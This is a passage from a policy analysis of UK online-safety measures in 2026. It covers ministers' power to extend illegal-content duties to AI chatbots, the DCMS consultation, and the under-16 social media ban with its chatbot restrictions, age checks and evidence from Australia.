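Most of the delay came after Parliament had done what Kendall asked. The Act passed less than 11 weeks after the February announcement, but the government then took more than seven months to open a consultation on using the power. Kendall was in office for only the first 12 weeks of that period, and the abolition of her department probably made the work harder for her successors.

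### Harm that is not illegal

Kendall had described chatbots as a danger to children, but section 216A is about crime. The duties it lets ministers extend to AI services include the illegal content duties but not the children's safety duties, which deal with legal but harmful content.

If the companion app encouraged the 14-year-old to harm herself, regulations could require the company to reduce the risk of such replies, because DCMS treats content that encourages suicide or self-harm as illegal content that the new rules should address. If the app told her that nobody else understands her, or kept her talking through the night, it would probably not be breaking any law. Regulations can deal with a chatbot's design, but only "so far as relating to" illegal AI-generated content or the use of the service for priority offences. A rule against designs that foster dependence would be hard to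 justify on that basis alone.

Kidron's amendments would have dealt with some of these harms for under-18s. The government responded by considering restrictions on children's use of chatbots separately, in its consultation on children's wellbeing online. Age limits would not help adults, and Ofcom found in November 2026 that adults as well as children were turning to chatbots for companionship.

The case for starting with illegal content is that the Act already defines it, and Ofcom and the companies have experience with the duties that go with it. Emotional dependence is much harder to define, and a badly written rule could restrict a chatbot that comforts lonely people and does them no harm.

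### The consultation of December 2026

DCMS opened its consultation on 8 December 2026, under the online safety minister, Ian Murray. The department proposes to bring more chatbots under the Act and asks which services the new rules should cover and what their providers should have to do. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Each provider would have to work out how likely its service is to generate illegal content and lower that risk, and Ofcom could investigate and fine those that did not.

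One of Kidron's worries was that ministers would use a wide power narrowly. The breadth of the consultation addresses that only for now, because DCMS has not committed itself to regulating all the services it is asking about. Section 216A would let it exempt some kinds of service or set a threshold below which the duties do not apply. Exempting small services would spare small firms the cost of compliance, but it could also leave out a little-known companion app with a young and vulnerable audience.

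Murray said that parents should not have to wonder what a chatbot is saying to their child "behind a closed door". The proposals would address that concern only where the chatbot's words are illegal or help someone commit a crime. DCMS itself points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to see. Ofcom will have the same difficulty checking whether companies comply, since no other user is there to report a bad reply.

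The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. No draft will be ready before then, so the government still has to produce the progress report by 31 December 2026. If both Houses approve the regulations, Ofcom may need to write guidance or a code of practice for the new duties, which took it a year and a half for the original Act.

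## The under-16 consultation and the social media ban

The section 216A power covers only crime and illegal content. Kendall consulted separately on the wider question of what children should be able to use online, which led to a plan to ban social media for under-16s. Six months before announcing the ban, she had argued against keeping smartphones from children until they were 16.

### How Kendall came to back a ban

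At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's December 2025 hearing, Dr Lauren Sullivan asked Kendall whether she would consider a smartphone ban for children. Kendall said she was not currently in favour of one until 16, though she was pleased that most schools did not allow phones. To explain why, she asked how children were going to cope if they had "nothing until you are 16" (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025, Q62). She added that her views had not changed since 2018, when she sat on the committee and collected evidence from schools in her constituency.

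Kendall's December argument against a smartphone ban also applies to a social media ban, because a teenager who first opens TikTok at 16 still has to learn to cope with it. She did not strictly reverse her position when she backed a social media ban, though, since a 15-year-old with no social media accounts can still use a phone for messages, maps and homework.

Kendall announced the consultation on 20 January 2026 and at first stayed neutral on its outcome. Her written statement of 2 March, repeated in the Lords and published in UK Parliament's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), promised powers to act on the consultation's findings "without prejudging its outcomes". In April, a page on her website, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), still presented a ban as one of several options. The consultation closed on 26 May. Two days later she quoted figures from it in a media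 interview, and DSIT then published a preliminary analysis. On 15 June she and Starmer announced the ban.

Kendall explained the choice of a ban to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). She said a ban was simple for parents, who were "crying out for help", and that the public response in favour had been overwhelming (Q47). She also said the companies had had countless opportunities to make their platforms safe and had failed (Q41). She listed the ban among the three things she was proudest of in the job.

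Kendall did not claim that research had settled the matter. In December she had told the committee that a perfect randomised trial would take over three years, and that she wanted to move quickly if she had to. Her expert panel was still working in June. Its preliminary view was that social media had small effects when averaged across all young people, with known harms for those at high risk and benefits for some. The panel considered features that encourage excessive use a credible concern. Public demand probably influenced the decision more than the research did.

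### What the consultation asked and what people answered

DSIT ran three surveys: a full one open to anybody, one for parents and carers, and one for people aged 10 to 21. According to the consultation's web page, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), they asked about:

- a minimum age for social media, and what it should be;
- age restrictions on other services, such as games and AI chatbots;
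- limits on risky functions and on features that encourage excessive use, such as infinite scrolling and autoplay;
- age checks, and whether to raise the age at which children can consent to the use of their data;
- phones in schools and better support for parents.

*Growing up in the online world* (2026), DSIT's June progress statement, gives the results. In total, 116,211 people took part in the surveys and the polls DSIT ran alongside them, including more than 54,000 parents and 14,000 children. Among parents who answered the consultation, 90% supported a minimum age of at least 16 for social media. Only 19% of the children and young people consulted wanted that limit on every platform, although 66% supported age restrictions on at least some. Of the parents, 11% thought the benefits of social media outweighed its risks, compared with 40% of the children.

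Kendall wrote in her foreword that nine in ten parents wanted social media banned for under-16s. The figure comes from parents who chose to answer a government consultation, and they may have felt more strongly than other parents. Two-thirds of young people backed action, as the government also said, but most of them wanted something narrower than the policy it announced. DSIT acknowledged that children tended to prefer restrictions on particular functions.

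DSIT's full government response, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), published the answers on chatbots in July. In the full survey, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of those aged 16 to 21 who answered the children's survey. In the same age group, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. Respondents also valued chatbots for education, learning and creativity, which may be why the government did not propose a general age limit for them.

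### A second power to make regulations

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers carry out most of this without a new Act. They can make regulations in response to the consultation, including ones that restrict or ban the use of online services by children of certain ages. Starmer announced the idea on 16 February, and the government added the power to a Bill already before Parliament, as it did with section 216A.

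Unlike section 216A, this power covers only children, but it can apply to legal services and features. Stephenson Harwood suggested that it might therefore partly address chatbot replies that are legal but dangerous to children.

The government can also use the power again, and said in July that it would if the first protections did not work. Ministers could therefore tighten or relax the rules after the ban begins.

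### What the government decided

In DSIT's press release *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), the government said it planned to follow Australia, the first country to introduce such a ban. The Australian rules apply to services that have social interaction as a main purpose, let users connect and post material, and use either a recommendation algorithm or features such as an endless feed. DSIT named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X. It did not intend to include the messaging services WhatsApp and Signal, and promised narrow exemptions for services such as educational sites, online shops and music streaming.

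Companies have a duty not to offer their services to under-16s. The government added limits for older teenagers and for other kinds of service. The table combines the June and July decisions.

| | Under 16 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Not allowed | Allowed, but closed from midnight to 6am by default, with autoplay and personalised feeds off |
| Livestreaming and contact with strangers, including in games | Not allowed | Off by default |
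| Chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Sexual features in other chatbots | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Other chatbots | Allowed, with compulsory breaks | Allowed, with compulsory breaks |

The livestreaming rule concerns children who broadcast. In the summary by Internet Matters, under-16s would not be able to create or host a livestream.

The default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds, which they can switch off when they feel ready, partly address the question Kendall raised in December about how children would cope. DSIT had tried three stricter limits with around 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their families for four weeks: 15 minutes a day on each app, no social media apps, or a curfew from 9pm to 7am. Families in each group reported benefits such as better sleep and concentration, but some teenagers felt isolated. The curfew interfered least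 with their social lives.

These trials were short, and the results rest on what families said in interviews. The evidence that teenagers leave default settings unchanged is better. When Ofcom tested some default settings on a mock social media platform, 95% of participants still had them on at the end, although people may behave differently on an app they really use.

### Which chatbots children could still use

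The government described the chatbots it wanted to ban for under-18s in several ways. The June press release refers to "romantic companion" chatbots, designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play. In the progress statement, the test is whether a service primarily offers sexualised content. The law firm CMS (2026) reported that Kendall's ban would cover chatbots that primarily offer "sexual or romantic role-play". An app that plays a devoted boyfriend but never discusses sex would fall within the ban if romance were enough, but probably not if the content had to be sexual.

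General-purpose chatbots present a similar problem. One passage in the progress statement would stop them offering children features that "enable" sexually explicit content, but Kendall's foreword refers to features "specifically designed" to enable it. The narrower wording might not cover an assistant that has no special adult mode but could still take part in sexual role-play if a child asked. Under the July response, regulations would define which chatbots its measures cover.

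Children could keep using general-purpose assistants, homework helpers and companion apps without sexual content. The July response added compulsory breaks for all under-18s, and experts would advise on their length and frequency. It exempted chatbots typically used in business or customer service. In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, Kendall told MPs that some therapy apps might have benefits and that she was assessing the evidence with the Department of Health. By July the government was prepared to ban children from some chatbots that gave harmful mental health advice if other regulation proved insufficient.

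The 14-year-old could therefore keep her private companion app if it had no sexual features. A compulsory break would interrupt an app that kept her talking through the night, but would not change what the app said to her afterwards.

The July response also said that the Act already covered most of the chatbots children used most. It gave no figures, but if that is right, standalone chatbots made up less of children's chatbot use than Kendall's warnings might have suggested.

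Kendall again described a plan as if it were law. She told the Commons on 15 June that Britain was "today" becoming the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s. On 1 July, in an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, she said "we have banned" them. The government had announced the ban but not yet made the regulations for it. In her July plan, Kendall included only the social media ban in the first set of regulations and promised the others within a year.

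### How companies would check ages

Companies would have to use "highly effective age assurance", the standard that already applies to pornography under the Act. Many adults would not need a new check for the social media ban. DCMS's fact sheet *New rules to protect children online* (2026) explains that a platform could rely on an account more than 16 years old, a linked credit card or an email address that had already passed an age check. Other adults might only need a facial age estimate.

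It is harder to establish that somebody is 16 than that they are 18. Credit card checks don't help, because people under 18 cannot have a card in their own name, and a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old can look much alike. Kendall asked Ofcom for a rapid study of which methods would work at 16, and DSIT expected it in October. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concluded that highly effective checks work when companies implement them properly, but its early findings came from pornography, social media and dating services under the existing rules.

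### Would safer design protect children better?

The NSPCC believed that enforced age limits and safer design would protect children better than a blanket ban. When launching the consultation, the government had acknowledged in *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children* that children's charities feared a ban would drive children elsewhere.

Kendall responded to calls for safety by design by saying that the companies "had their chance to make it safe and they failed" (Q41). Ofcom had found no significant change in the harmful content children saw, which supports her criticism of the companies, but the evidence does not show that a ban would do better. If platforms have not enforced their existing minimum ages, they may not enforce a higher one either. The expert panel's concern about particular features also fits the charity's approach at least as well as hers.

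*Children Online*, published in May by the trade body techUK, objected from the industry's side. It argued that Ofcom should strengthen risk assessments under the Act, service by service, because bans on particular features could not keep pace with the technology. It also opposed fixed lists of named services because they would soon be out of date. The last point is good, and the government partly accepted it by defining platforms by their features. The case for relying on risk assessments is weaker, because companies already had to carry them out and Kendall was responding to the results.

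The Molly Rose Foundation wanted a new Online Safety Act. Its *Our Consultation Response* strongly supported further action but said that families needed confidence that the changes would last. Kendall did not offer a new Act. She told the committee that the ban and the existing Act were "not an either/or", and that companies must still meet all their duties under the Act because some children would remain on their platforms (Q40). She also conceded part of the foundation's case, saying that the Act had taken eight years and concentrated on content, and that she needed to start looking at more of the features and functions of platforms as well (Q48).

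### Evasion, and what happened in Australia

Australia's ban is the best test so far of whether a ban works, and its early results were poor. DSIT's progress statement cites research by the Australian regulator, eSafety, indicating that many children who already used the banned platforms still had accounts and that some were getting around the restrictions. Australian charities also worried that children would move to less safe parts of the internet.

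Kendall did not dispute this. She told the committee that many British children would get around the ban too, even with better age checks, and that for her the ban was "probably even more about future generations" (Q40). She hoped that a child who is now six would grow up without expecting to have an account at 12, much as children do not expect to buy alcohol. This aim is reasonable, but nobody will know for years whether the ban has achieved it, and it offers little to a 14-year-old who already has several accounts. The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, will fund independent studies of the ban's effect on young people's mental health.

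British children who get past age checks mostly use simple methods. In Internet Matters research that DSIT cited in July, 32% of children admitted getting past age checks. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth, used by 13% of those aged 9 to 16, and borrowing someone else's account, used by 9%. A proper age check should stop children using a false date of birth, but not necessarily a borrowed account.

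The government decided not to ban or age-restrict VPNs, which hide a user's location and so can make a British child appear to be abroad. Kape Technologies, which owns VPN services, had warned that age checks would affect the privacy of millions of adults. TechUK and the NSPCC also opposed restrictions. The NSPCC did so because VPNs help children protect their personal information. Kendall's department asked Ofcom to research how platforms could detect evasion, and wanted it to report on how many children were avoiding the ban within the first year.

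### What Lisa Nandy kept and changed

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, took over the policy in July. Her first large announcement, on 8 September, concerned a different problem. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (Nandy, 2026), she promised a new law requiring major technology companies to build protections into devices so that children could not take, share or view nude images. In June, the government had given the industry three months to propose its own measures. Apple and Google had offered significant commitments, but Nandy judged them inadequate to the scale of the problem.

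She thanked Kendall, who was in the chamber, for her ambition on the issue. Kendall does not appear to have commented publicly on the social media ban since leaving office.

Nandy kept the ban. The government's fact sheet, updated on 18 September, still included the Australian model, the same age limits and a start in spring 2027. Peters (2026) reported in *Gower's MP wants social media firms made to prove the under-16 ban* that 37 Labour MPs asked Nandy in November for tougher age checks, more accountability for platforms and privacy safeguards.

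The government laid the first regulations in Parliament on 8 December 2026, and the ban will begin on 26 May 2027. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the regulations apply to platforms that let users see other people's content and have either an infinite feed or persuasive features, such as likes and recommendation algorithms, together with prominent ways to interact. Ofcom will publish the list of platforms in May. The government expects the list to include Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest, as well as the six platforms that Kendall named. Discord and Pinterest were not on the Australian list that DSIT published in June. Emily Darlington had pointed out to Kendall in July that children could spend hours on Discord despite a ban.

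Nandy has until May 2027 to lay regulations on two other parts of Kendall's package, livestreaming and contact with strangers. The regulations will now allow an exception where a company satisfies the government that it can manage the feature safely for children. For 16- and 17-year-olds, DCMS promised overnight curfews and no autoplay by default, but did not mention the personalised feeds that Kendall had also planned to switch off.

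The Conservatives called the regulations a welcome step but wanted more action on addictive design. Anna Sabine, for the Liberal Democrats, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). She said children could still scroll without an account, platforms could recategorise themselves, and games such as Roblox had escaped age checks.

She was right about scrolling without an account, at least when the ban begins. DCMS plans to deal with that, and with strangers in games, in the later regulations. Recategorising is less clearly a loophole, because a platform can leave the ban by removing the features that bring it within the definition, such as its infinite feed. Kendall had refused in July to discuss lifting the ban for companies that improved, but her June plan left out services that did not meet the criteria. If a large platform redesigned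 itself to keep its younger users, the ban would have produced some of the safer design the NSPCC wanted.
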